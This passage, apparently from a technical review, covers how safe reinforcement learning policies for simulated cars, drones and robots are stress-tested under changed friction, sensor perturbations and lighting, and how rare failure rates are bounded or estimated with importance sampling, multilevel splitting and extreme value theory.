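metres to stop, where v is its speed, μ is the friction and g is 9.81. On a dry road that is 25 metres, plus the 20 metres it covers before braking, so the car never crashes. At a friction of 0.6 it crashes in 4% of episodes, at 0.4 in 21%, at 0.2 in 72%, and at 0.1 in all of them.

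The range of friction values tested can determine how robust a policy appears. The average crash rate is 8% over the three highest values and 39% over all five, so an experimenter who stops at 0.4 can report a fairly robust policy without having done anything wrong. It helps to publish the whole curve of crash rate against friction and to say which settings the robot could plausibly encounter.

### Disturbing a cart and a drone

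*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a set of simulated environments built partly for stress tests. One simulates a cart that balances a pole, and the others simulate simplified drones. Experimenters can randomise the starting state, the masses or the length of the pole. They can add noise, a lasting shift or a brief jolt to the controller's commands or sensor readings. They can also push the robot with forces that imitate wind. The software can repeat the same disturbances for every controller.

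Yuan and colleagues varied the length of the pole in a cart-pole system and, separately, the noise in the commands. They compared ordinary PPO with two versions trained for robustness and with two controllers that use a model of the cart's physics. Training PPO on random pole lengths made it more robust. RAP, which trains against an adversary that disturbs the commands, performed well with noisy commands but less well with a changed pole. The two model-based controllers seemed less sensitive to pole length than the learned policies, perhaps because even an inexact model helps a controller handle similar systems.

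A sweep like this compares whole controllers, including details unrelated to the idea being tested. One of the model-based controllers issued commands less often than it could have, to save computing time. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this let noise build up between commands and made the controller look worse.

### Random, gridded and adversarial perturbations

In a gridded test, the experimenter chooses the settings in advance, such as the five friction values for the car. The results support claims about those settings, and also an estimate of the overall crash rate if we know how often each setting occurs on real roads. But a grid can miss failures between its points, and it grows quickly with the number of factors. Five factors with ten values each make 100,000 combinations.

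In a random test, the experimenter draws perturbations from a distribution and can estimate the agent's average behaviour under that distribution, with a confidence interval. The test gives much less information about unlikely combinations of perturbations. For example, suppose an agent has ten sensor readings whose errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. If harm can occur only when each error has a particular sign, the required combination appears in only about one step in a thousand.

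An adversarial test searches for the most harmful perturbation within an allowed size. A failure it finds is real, but the test doesn't measure how often that failure would occur by chance. If the test finds no failure, the search may simply have been too weak to find one.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, compared random and adversarial tests on the same policies. They trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots with a Lagrangian method and a cost limit of 5. In one kind of task, the robot earns reward for running fast and incurs cost if it exceeds a speed limit or leaves its lane. In the other, it earns reward for following a circle that is wider than the safe region.

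Their perturbations change only what the agent observes. The robot's true state stays the same, as it would with a faulty sensor. Each number in the observation can shift by at most ε, which is the severity. The strongest attacks use a network, Q_c, trained to predict the future cost of each action. The attack that aims for maximum cost picks the false observation

$$\nu(s) = \arg\max_{\|\tilde{s}-s\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s})}\big[\,Q_c(s,a)\,\big]$$

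Here s is the true state and s̃ is the false observation. The agent chooses its action a from s̃, but the action takes effect in s. A second attack uses predicted return in place of predicted cost, so it tricks the agent into earning more reward.

The next table gives results for the running car with ε = 0.05, averaged over five seeds and 50 episodes per seed. Each episode lasts 200 steps. The last two columns show policies trained with random noise and against the maximum-cost attack.

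| Perturbation | Return, standard policy | Cost, standard policy | Cost, trained with noise | Cost, trained against attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 561 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 553 | 16.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Largest change in action | 501 | 0.04 | 3.5 | 0.0 |
| Same, only in risky states | 559 | 3.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Maximum cost | 625 | 184.0 | 183.8 | 0.0 |
| Maximum return | 625 | 184.1 | 183.9 | 0.02 |

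All the perturbations have the same maximum size, but the standard policy's cost ranges from almost nothing to 184. The attack that changes the agent's actions as much as possible comes from ordinary reinforcement learning, where it lowers return effectively. Here it also lowered return, but it kept the car away from danger, so an experimenter who used only this attack would have concluded that the policy was safe.

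The maximum-return attack works because any policy that earns more than the best safe policy must break the constraint, or it would itself be the best safe policy. An attack that raises the best safe policy's return at all therefore makes it unsafe. The attack is also hard to notice for an operator who monitors only return, because the car appeared to improve slightly as its return rose from 561 to 625.

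Policies trained with three other methods had the same weakness. Their average costs on this task were near zero without perturbations and between 23 and 168 under the maximum-cost attack.

Liu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the expected cost under any perturbation of size ε. If the policy meets the limit d without perturbations, the bound is

$$d + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

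L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities can change with the observation, C_m is the highest cost of a single step, γ is the discount per step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The bound suggests that smoother policies are harder to attack, but it is too loose to certify the policies in the experiments. On the circling tasks, a step costs at most 1 and the discount is 0.995, so the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200. The bound passes 200 once Lε reaches about 0.0012. At ε = 0.05, L would have to be below about 0.025 to keep the bound under 200, and a policy with such a small L would barely react to its sensors.

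### How hard the adversary has to search

In theory, a policy that stays within its cost limit under the true maximum-cost attack is safe under every perturbation of that size. But Liu and colleagues ran an approximation of that attack, which relies on a learned prediction of cost and a limited number of search steps, and it can fall well short of the true maximum. On the circling car, the maximum-cost attack raised the standard policy's cost to 39, while the maximum-return attack raised it to 89. On a running drone trained with random noise, the cost was 0.04 under the maximum-cost attack and 33 under the maximum-return attack, so a test that used only the former would have missed the failure.

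Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) ran a more thorough search in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*. For each training method and task, they trained 2,328 attackers of three kinds, each with different settings, and ran each for 1,000 episodes. The earlier evaluations they cite used 30, 50 or 216 attackers. Evaluating eight methods on three tasks took about 33,000 hours of processor time, not counting the training of the policies.

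These experiments measured return but not cost. They show that a policy's return without attacks can be a poor guide to its return under attack. On HalfCheetah, a policy trained with the WocaR-RL method had a return of 5,666 without attacks and −89 under the worst kind of attack. A policy trained with the Radial method had a lower return without attacks, 4,054, but still had 4,028 under the worst kind of attack.

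Even with a search of this size, the results are somewhat optimistic. Andam and colleagues ran the full set of attacks on several candidate policies and reported the one that did best, so they used the same test to choose the policy and to score it. Picking a checkpoint for its best score creates the same bias. Scoring the chosen policy against a new set of attackers would remove the bias, but would take considerable computation.

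### Perturbations the policy has already met

Testing a policy on the same perturbation it was trained on overstates its robustness. For example, the noise-trained car in the table had a cost of 1.0 under random noise, within the limit of 5, but the maximum-cost attack raised it to 183.8, practically the same as for the standard policy.

Training against strong attacks helped much more, but left a similar gap. On all six of Liu and colleagues' tasks, policies trained against the maximum-cost attack stayed within the cost limit under that attack. Under the maximum-return attack, they exceeded it on five of the six, with costs between 5.3 and 13.5, though these were still far below the standard policies' costs on most tasks. This training reduced return by about 10% on the running car and 40% on the circling car.

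The perturbations were also the same size in training and testing, so the results don't show what happens when they are slightly larger. Liu and colleagues used a larger ε for the cars than for the other robots because the car tasks were easier to train. This is sensible for an experiment, but it means the perturbation size reflects what the algorithm could handle rather than how wrong a real sensor might be.

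A stricter design keeps the test conditions out of training. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) train an agent, called the guide, to move around safely in a controlled environment without any task. They then transfer it to an environment with different dynamics, which the guide could not access during training. There, a second agent, the student, learns the task, and the guide takes over once the student incurs any cost. Only the guide is fixed, so the test measures safety while the student is still learning.

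To prepare the guide for unknown dynamics, Zubia and colleagues disturb its actions during training, either at random or with an adversary, or reward it for acting more randomly. They reason that a change in friction or mass acts like a disturbance to the robot's movements. They report that disturbed guides tended to have lower worst-case costs without losing overall performance, and that some transfers involved no violations. RAP's difficulty with a changed pole suggests that training with disturbances doesn't always prepare an agent for changed dynamics. The two studies used different tasks and adversaries, so their results don't contradict each other, but robustness to one kind of disturbance is weak evidence of robustness to another.

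The more common approach is domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other properties at random during training. *SPiDR*, which presents a method for moving policies from simulators to real robots, describes this approach as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour. One likely reason is that a policy's average cost over many settings can meet the limit even if the policy is dangerous in a few of them. *SPiDR* instead builds uncertainty about the simulator into the safety constraint.

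### Unfamiliar colours and lighting

Vision-language-action models rely on camera images, so they can fail when only the appearance of a scene changes. Li, Yin and colleagues point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) that one perception error can carry through a long sequence of actions.

In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) tested two training methods for vision-language-action models, SafeVLA and ShieldVLA, with colours and lighting that did not appear in training. SafeVLA is a Lagrangian method. ShieldVLA trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe. If the network estimates that it can, the policy learns only from reward. Otherwise, the policy learns only to regain safety. After training, Tayal and Nambi froze the policies and changed the main colours in the scene, the lighting, or both, running 200 episodes for each variant.

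Each cell in the table below shows the share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal without any violation, followed by the average cost per episode.

| Task | Method | Nominal | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, navigation | SafeVLA | 34% / 14.6 | 29% / 22.6 | 30% / 22.7 | 30% / 22.7 |
| Wheeled robot, navigation | ShieldVLA | 54% / 6.9 | 51% / 7.8 | 59% / 5.7 | 51% / 10.7 |
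| Household robot, navigation | SafeVLA | 59% / 1.8 | 54% / 3.4 | 59% / 2.3 | 56% / 3.3 |
| Household robot, navigation | ShieldVLA | 68% / 1.4 | 70% / 1.2 | 64% / 0.9 | 70% / 0.8 |
| Household robot, fetching | SafeVLA | 34% / 9.0 | 31% / 15.1 | 32% / 8.3 | 30% / 12.7 |
| Household robot, fetching | ShieldVLA | 49% / 5.5 | 45% / 6.2 | 45% / 6.3 | 45% / 7.2 |

ShieldVLA had the lower cost in every condition, including nominal ones, so part of its lead is not due to robustness. With both changes, the wheeled robot's cost rose by 8.1 with SafeVLA and by 3.8 with ShieldVLA, an increase of about 55% for each. ShieldVLA is therefore more robust on this task if judged by the absolute increase, but simply safer to begin with if judged by the relative increase. The evidence is clearer on household navigation, where SafeVLA's cost rose and ShieldVLA's fell.

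Varying one factor at a time can miss how factors interact, as the wheeled robot's results show. With ShieldVLA, new colours raised the cost by 0.9 and new lighting lowered it by 1.2, but both together raised it by 3.8. Separate severity curves for colour and lighting would not have predicted this increase, because the individual effects add up to a slight decrease.

Tayal and Nambi attribute the results to the safety network, which they say becomes more cautious in unfamiliar scenes and steers the policy into recovery earlier. This conflicts with their description of the method, in which the safety network shapes the policy during training and the robot then runs without it. The policy may have learned to act more cautiously, but the experiment doesn't test that. The changes were also mild compared with many real failures. The tests used three new colours and two kinds of lighting, with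 every object in its usual shape and place, so they give little evidence about performance with fog, glare or a blocked lens.

### Simulators at the extremes

Colour changes are easy to simulate correctly, but physical changes are harder because engineers usually build and check simulators under ordinary conditions. A tyre model based on measurements from dry and wet roads may make badly wrong predictions for ice. Results at the highest severities, usually the most interesting ones, would then reflect the tyre model more than the policy. In work on robot arms, for example, Fan and colleagues doubted the brief contact forces that considerably changed their violation rates.

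Measuring the real system at a few harsh settings and comparing it with the simulator would help. When that is impossible, the experimenter can test the policy on a set of plausible simulators instead of one. Zubia and colleagues formalise this as an uncertainty set, which contains all the dynamics the new environment might have. They prove that a policy stays safe after the transfer if it is safe under all dynamics within a large enough distance of the training dynamics. The theorem doesn't give this distance, because it depends on the new environment, which nobody can measure in advance. The relationship between the distance and the strength of the training disturbances is known only for special cases.

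To score a guide, they compare the cost of the student's first episode, C_guided, with the first-episode cost of an agent that learns from scratch, C_scratch:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\max(d, C_{\text{guided}}) - \max(d, C_{\text{scratch}})}{\max(d, C_{\text{scratch}})}\right]$$

With a limit of 25, a guide that halves the cost from 100 to 50 scores −0.5. Any cost below the limit counts as 25, so being safer than required doesn't improve the score.

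Zubia and colleagues use both the worst score over the whole set of simulators and the scores on the worst fraction p of the dynamics. They add the second measure because each score contains some noise, so the worst of many tends to be an unlucky measurement. With 100 simulators and p = 0.1, the second measure covers the ten in which the guide did worst. It resembles CVaR but selects bad conditions instead of bad episodes. A policy that fails in one episode out of ten on every surface has a bad CVaR 0.1 on each of them, while its score may hardly vary between surfaces.

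### When no controller can stay safe

When conditions are severe enough, no policy can avoid a violation. The driving policy crashed in every episode at a friction coefficient of 0.1, but even a perfect driver would have crashed, because a car at that speed needs 204 metres to stop. The next table compares the policy with a reference controller that brakes at once. The comparison assumes the car can't steer around the obstacle.

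| Friction | Crashes, policy | Crashes, reference | Avoidable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| 0.4 | 21% | 1% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 52% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last column shows that the policy's one-second delay has the largest effect at frictions of 0.4 and 0.2, where a better policy would help most. The policy's curve alone suggests only that it gets steadily worse. In the last row, with an obstacle 150 metres ahead, the reference hits it at about 10 metres per second and the policy at about 12, a difference that the crash rate doesn't measure. A controller can make a violation smaller even when it can't prevent it, so the comparison should include the violation magnitude.

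For most robots, no formula gives the best possible reaction, so the experimenter can use the best available controller as the reference, perhaps one with information that the tested policy lacks. Tayal and Nambi did this under nominal conditions on a simple steering task. They trained one version of their method with the exact distance to the nearest obstacle, while the ordinary version had to estimate safety from images. The informed version had an average cost of 1.13 and the ordinary one 1.30, so missing information accounts for only a small part of the cost. But the informed version is also a learned policy, and it reached the goal safely in just 38% of episodes, so its remaining cost could well be avoidable. A reference controller gives only a lower bound on the best achievable safety.

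The alternative is to work out the set of recoverable states, from which at least one policy can stay safe forever. Control engineers do this with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the theory behind ShieldVLA. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative when state s violates the constraint, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the distance required. The value of a starting state s₀ is

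$$V(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \gamma^t\, \ell(s_t)$$

The minimum is the value at the worst moment of the trajectory, and the maximum is taken over policies to get the one whose worst moment is least bad. If V is negative, every policy eventually violates the constraint. The discount γ makes the value easier to learn without changing its sign. For the braking car, a state is recoverable if the distance to the obstacle is at least v²/(2μg).

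An experimenter who knows this set can leave out episodes that start outside it, or count them separately. The check has to use the state at the start of the episode, because every crash passes through an unrecoverable state just before impact, and checking then would excuse all of them. In the example, the episode starts with the car already at 20 metres per second. If it started earlier, with ice visible on the road, a policy could slow down in advance and avoid many of the crashes that are counted as unavoidable here.

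The recoverable set shrinks as conditions get harsher, so the experimenter must recompute it for each setting. Classical methods require known dynamics and a grid over all states, which becomes impractical for robots with many joints or cameras. A neural network can estimate the set instead, as in ShieldVLA, but its errors are likely to be largest in unfamiliar conditions, where an accurate estimate matters most for the stress test.

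A test can also make the task unattainable while safety remains attainable. Yuan and colleagues included an "impossible" task in which a drone had to follow a path that ran outside its permitted region. It could stay safe by giving up part of the path. One learning-based controller found this compromise, while PPO with a safety filter struggled to balance safety and path following. Zubia and colleagues note that there may be no policy that is safe under every version of the dynamics if the versions differ too much. In the environments they tested, however, the agent always had an action with zero cost, so it could stay safe by doing nothing. On tasks like these, a flat violation curve may come from a policy that stops attempting the task as conditions get harsher, which only the return curve would show.

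## Estimating failures too rare to observe

A stress test can show how a policy fails, but not how often it will fail in normal use. For a car, or a robot that works near people, even one serious failure in a million episodes may be too many. Most of the evaluations described so far ran between 10 and 1,000 episodes per policy, so they would usually contain no such failure. The experimenter then needs to know what a test without failures shows about the failure rate, and how to learn more without running millions of episodes.

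### What a clean record proves

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each episode, where "failure" has a fixed definition, such as a collision. If the episodes are independent, the probability of n episodes in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The experimenter can rule out any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The borderline value solves

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

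The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and ln 20 is 2.996. The next table compares this bound with Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound that *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives for the same situation.

| Episodes without a failure | Upper bound on p | As odds | Bound from Hoeffding's inequality |
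|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 1 in 34 | 13.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1 in 334 | 4.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 1 in 3,339 | 1.4% |

Hoeffding's inequality holds for averages of any bounded quantity, so it does not use the fact that no failures occurred. To rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million episodes without a failure, while the exact calculation requires about 3,000.

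The 95% confidence level means that a policy whose failure probability p is above the bound has at most a 5% chance of completing all n episodes without a failure. Estimating how likely the policy is to be safe also requires a starting belief about p, and Corso and colleagues describe a Bayesian method that updates this belief after every episode. If every value of p seems equally plausible at the start, the Bayesian limit is almost identical to 3/n.

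The bound applies only if the test episodes are independent and come from the same distribution as the episodes in real use. Running a deterministic policy 1,000 times from the same state in a deterministic simulator counts as one trial, because every run is identical. If one failure occurs, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If an engineer then fixes the policy, the count restarts at zero because the earlier episodes tested a different policy.

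*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the amount of testing needed with a car company for which one at-fault crash would outweigh the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should deploy the car only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles, and it would need about 300 million miles without a crash to be 95% confident of that. A hundred cars averaging 30 miles per hour, day and night, would take more than eleven years to drive that far.

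### Ten policies and one training method

Many papers pool the episodes of several trained policies, which makes the number of trials look larger than it is for some purposes. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) trained each of their methods with ten seeds and evaluated every policy for 1,000 episodes. Their method, PS2-RL, first trains a backup policy that steers the system into a small region where a simple controller is provably safe. A built-in safety filter then changes each action of the main policy as little as possible while ensuring that the backup policy can still reach that region. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a path that goes outside its lane, but the vehicle must stay in the lane. In the other, a drone flies a vertical loop that extends above a ceiling it must not cross. PS2-RL had no violations in the 10,000 pooled episodes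 for each task.

With 95% confidence, the average failure probability of these ten policies is therefore below 0.03%. One of them could still fail in up to 0.3% of episodes if the other nine never fail. Neither figure applies to a policy from an eleventh training run. A claim about the training method has only ten trials behind it, one per policy, and the same calculation with n = 10 gives a bound of 26%. Running a million episodes per policy would not lower this bound, but training 100 policies would lower it to about 3%.

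The baselines in the same experiments show that this is a practical concern. On the drone task, CPO was safe in 70.0% of all episodes. Yun and colleagues also report an interquartile mean of 83.3%, which averages the middle half of the seeds. Seven policies that never crossed the ceiling and three that always did would produce exactly these two numbers, because software usually drops the two best and two worst of ten seeds, and five of the remaining six would be safe. A Lagrangian method on the lane task had 30.0% and 16.7%, which fits three policies that were always safe and seven that never were. If so, the 10,000 episodes contained hardly more information about either training method than ten episodes would have. (The interquartile mean is also an odd choice for safety, since it leaves out the worst policies.)

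The better argument in PS2-RL for the eleventh policy is a proof that the safety filter works whatever the main policy has learned, provided that the dynamics are known and deterministic and that the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can recover. The software checks the constraints only at a finite number of points along the escape route, but the clean record suggests that this caused no violations in the simulator. Testing in simulation is worthwhile even for methods with guarantees, since MPS, which Yun and colleagues also class as provably safe, had violations in 2.2% of lane-keeping episodes. However, simulation cannot show that a real drone follows the dynamics assumed in the proof.

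### Making failures more common on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes by testing mostly in dangerous conditions and then correcting for it. The experimenter needs a probability distribution p(x) for the conditions x in real use, and chooses another distribution q(x) that makes failures more common. After running N episodes with conditions drawn from q, they count each failure with a weight:

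$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{episode } i \text{ fails}\}$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The weight is small for conditions that occur more often in the test than in reality. On average, the estimate equals the true failure probability, as long as q gives nonzero probability to every condition that can cause a failure.

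Suppose a delivery robot encounters ice in 1 episode out of 10,000, falls over in half of those episodes, and never falls on dry ground, so its failure probability is 0.00005 per episode. An ordinary test of 1,000 episodes has a 95% chance of recording no falls. If the experimenter makes half of the 1,000 episodes icy, the robot falls about 250 times. Each fall is weighted by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005. Its standard error is about 5% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need nearly 7 million episodes for the same precision.

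The estimate can be badly wrong if the experimenter overlooks a kind of failure. Suppose the robot also falls in 1 out of 5,000 episodes on dry ground, for a reason nobody has thought of, so that its true failure probability is about 0.00025. There is a 90% chance that none of the 500 dry test episodes contains such a fall, in which case the experimenter would report 0.00005, a fifth of the true value, with the same small standard error as before. If one dry fall does occur, its weight is about 2, and the estimate rises to about 0.002, eight times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many repetitions of the test, but most repetitions give a figure that is far too low. Checking for large weights, which Corso and colleagues describe as a warning sign, would not reveal the problem, because no weight in this example is above 2.

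The estimate depends just as much on the assumed distribution p. If ice is ten times as common as the experimenter believes, the robot will fall on ice ten times as often as estimated, and the test would not reveal the error.

In the example, the experimenter knew that ice was dangerous. The ideal q would produce only failures, in proportion to their real probabilities, but constructing it requires knowing the failure probability that the test is meant to estimate. Corso and colleagues describe two standard ways to approximate it when the dangerous conditions are unknown. One of them, the cross-entropy method, runs a batch of episodes, keeps the most dangerous 1% to 20%, adjusts q to produce more like them, and repeats until many episodes are actual failures.

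Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. For example, one episode in ten might bring a car within five metres of a pedestrian, and one in ten of those might bring it within three metres. If there are six such steps and the last is a collision, the probability of a collision is one in a million, but the experimenter only has to estimate probabilities of about one in ten. At each level, the algorithm discards the safer episodes, copies the dangerous ones and varies the copies slightly.

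Both methods need a score that shows how close an episode came to failure, such as the smallest distance to a pedestrian. They can miss failures that happen without a near miss first. The dangerous episodes kept after the early rounds may also all involve the same kind of failure.

### Searching for failures

Engineers often want only an example of a failure so that they can fix it. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification and distinguish it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. Optimisers, path planners and reinforcement learning can all search for failures. In adaptive stress testing, for example, an adversary controls disturbances such as the movements of pedestrians. It receives more reward for more probable disturbances and a penalty if the episode ends without a failure, so it learns to produce plausible accidents.

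Searching for failures doesn't by itself estimate their probability. Even the most likely failure may account for only a small share of all failures. A thousand attempts that find no failure don't justify an upper bound of 3/1,000 on the failure probability, because the search did not draw them from the distribution in real use. Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly the attempts cover the space of possible disturbances. These can help decide when to stop searching, but they aren't failure probabilities either.

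Uesato and colleagues show how search and estimation can use the same information. Their policies failed so rarely that they gave a search almost nothing to learn from. Earlier versions of each policy, saved from training, had failed much more often and probably in similar situations. The procedure had four steps:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, the stage of training, and whether the episode ended in failure.
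2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition.
3. Draw 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions and run the finished policy only on the one with the highest predicted risk.
4. Repeat with new starting conditions until the policy fails.

Unlike the false sensor readings in some stress tests, these starting conditions all come from the usual distribution, so the failures could occur in ordinary use. To estimate the failure probability, Uesato and colleagues used the same network for importance sampling. They accepted random starting conditions with a probability equal to the square root of the predicted risk, then weighted the failures to correct for this selection. The square root keeps more of the moderately risky conditions in the test, which gives the most precise estimate when the same starting condition leads to failure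 only some of the time.

They tried this on a simulated racing car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over. In the next table, the figures for finding a failure are medians over five policies. Estimation counts as successful if 95% of attempts come within a factor of three of the true probability.

| Task | Goal | Episodes, ordinary testing | Episodes, guided testing |
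|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Racing car | Estimate the probability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | Estimate the probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Guided testing found a humanoid failure with about 3,100 times fewer episodes, but estimated the probability of failure with only 34 times fewer. The reduction was smaller for estimation because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure that contributes much to the total, whereas a search needs to find only one weakness. The search also reduced time by less than it reduced episodes. Including the time to train the network, it was 61 times as fast for the humanoid and 27 times as fast for the car.

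Ordinary testing of the humanoid would have been misleading as well as slow. Training took fewer than 300,000 episodes, and a test of 300,000 episodes would still have had a 6.5% chance of missing every failure. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. After 500,000 episodes of ordinary testing, 36 of the 50 had not failed, so the experimenter could not tell which of them were more reliable. Guided testing selected a version that failed less than a third as often as ordinary testing's choice would have on average. Later versions weren't consistently more reliable than earlier ones, which is another reason not to evaluate only the last version.

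The main risk is that the finished policy fails in a way that earlier versions did not. The network would then assign a low risk to those situations, and the estimate would usually be too low, as with the robot's falls on dry ground. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary tests alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing but helps only if the overlooked failures are common enough to appear in those tests. They checked their own estimates by also running 5 million ordinary episodes for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Nobody can run that many with a real vehicle, so users would have to trust the method without a comparable check in the setting where they need it most.

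### Faster testing of self-driving cars

Rare failures are harder to estimate in road traffic, because a crash depends on a sequence of decisions by several drivers and almost every moment of ordinary driving is irrelevant to it. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train the cars around the vehicle being tested. These background cars learn from recordings of real traffic and sometimes make a dangerous manoeuvre. Before training, Feng and colleagues removed the moments in which nothing safety-critical was happening, because the few informative moments would otherwise be lost among them. Test vehicles then encounter more rare events in less time (Michigan Engineering, 2023).

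A test in which other drivers just behaved badly would exaggerate the crash rate. Feng and colleagues report that their accelerated test is unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same crash rate as normal driving would, so it can estimate the probability of a crash as well as find crashes. They estimate that it is 1,000 to 100,000 times more efficient. With a gain of that size, the company that needed 300 million miles would need between 3,000 and 300,000 miles.

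The study also included tests with a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway test track and an urban one. The car's movements, including any delay in its brakes and steering, were real, but augmented reality supplied simulated traffic, so collisions with other vehicles did no damage.

The estimate can be unbiased only relative to the traffic data it is based on. If real drivers do something that the recordings don't contain, the test will miss the resulting crashes however long it runs. Simulated traffic may also bypass the car's cameras and other sensors, and then the test can't show whether the car would have detected a real vehicle. The efficiency gain is therefore better evidence of how much testing it takes to measure a crash rate in a given model of traffic than of the crash rate on public roads.

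### Extrapolating from the tail

Extreme value theory uses the bad episodes that did occur to estimate the probability of worse ones that didn't. An experimenter runs n ordinary episodes, picks a high cost u, and looks only at the episodes with a cost C above u. For most common distributions, the excess over u approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution if u is high enough:

$$P(C - u \le z \mid C > u) \;\approx\; 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

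The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess. The shape ξ determines how quickly the tail dies out. A positive ξ means that very high costs remain fairly likely, a negative one means that costs have a maximum, and as ξ approaches zero the tail becomes exponential. The experimenter chooses the σ and ξ that fit the observed excesses best. If N_u episodes had a cost above u, the probability of a cost above u + z is then

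$$P(C > u + z) \;\approx\; \frac{N_u}{n}\left(1 + \frac{\xi z}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 episodes have a cost above 60, none reaches 200, and the best fit has σ = 20 and ξ = 0.05. The estimated probability of a cost above 200 is then about 1 in 8,000. But with only 50 excesses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.15. Raising ξ by one standard error, to 0.2, gives a probability of about 1 in 1,600, while lowering it by one, to −0.1, gives about 1 in 3.4 million. These probabilities differ by a factor of about 2,000, and σ is uncertain too.

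A higher u makes the formula more accurate but leaves fewer episodes to fit. The fit may also assign probability to physically impossible costs. If a robot can incur a cost of at most 1 per step in an episode of 1,000 steps, a total cost of 1,200 is impossible, but any positive ξ gives it some probability. The CVaR measurements in the benchmark comparisons avoided these problems because they only averaged the worst episodes observed, but they gave no information about anything worse.

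Extrapolation also assumes that the rare event is a more severe version of something already in the data. For example, a robot that sometimes spends 150 steps in a hazard may occasionally spend 200 for the same reasons. But if its camera fails once in 50,000 episodes, the failure may cause a kind of harm that didn't occur in the first 1,000, even in a milder form. For failures that either happen or don't, such as collisions, the experimenter can fit a distribution to the distances of near misses and extrapolate to a distance of zero. This estimates the probability only of collisions that develop from the same causes as the near misses.

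### Fitting the tail during training

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the same formula to train policies. Their method, EVO, builds on CPO and adds a margin for high-cost episodes. With J_C for the expected cost, the constraint becomes

$$J_C + q \le d, \qquad q = \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(\Big(1 - \frac{\nu n}{N}\Big)^{-\xi} - 1\right)$$

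Here n is the total number of samples, N is the number with a cost above the mean, and σ and ξ come from a fit to those N samples. ν determines how far into the tail the margin reaches. If 40% of the samples are above the mean and ν is 0.3, the margin extends to the cost that only 10% of samples exceed. If that cost is 12 above the mean and the limit is 25, the mean may be at most 13.

In effect, EVO lowers the cost limit by an amount that depends on the spread of recent costs. It also learns more often from samples with unusually high costs or rewards, on the grounds that these are scarce and informative.

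EVO models the tail less exactly than the theory suggests. It starts the tail at the mean, although the formula is reliable only for a high starting point. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the fit can be poor when extreme and normal costs are not clearly separated, but the formula fitted their training data better than a bell curve did. They generally used about 20 samples per fit, which gives ξ a standard error of about 0.2.

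To get more data, they include costs from earlier policies, multiplying each cost by how much more or less likely the current policy is to take the same action. This gives the correct average but distorts the tail. If the current policy is half as likely to take an action that cost 100, that cost enters the fit as 50, when it should count as half an observation of 100.

The value of ν also changes during training, rising while the average cost is above the limit and falling towards zero while it is below. A policy that meets the ordinary limit therefore gradually loses its extra margin, and no rule keeps the share of episodes above the limit at a level the designer chose. Gao and colleagues' proof about this share compares an upper bound for EVO with an upper bound for methods that constrain the average, but a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee fewer violations.

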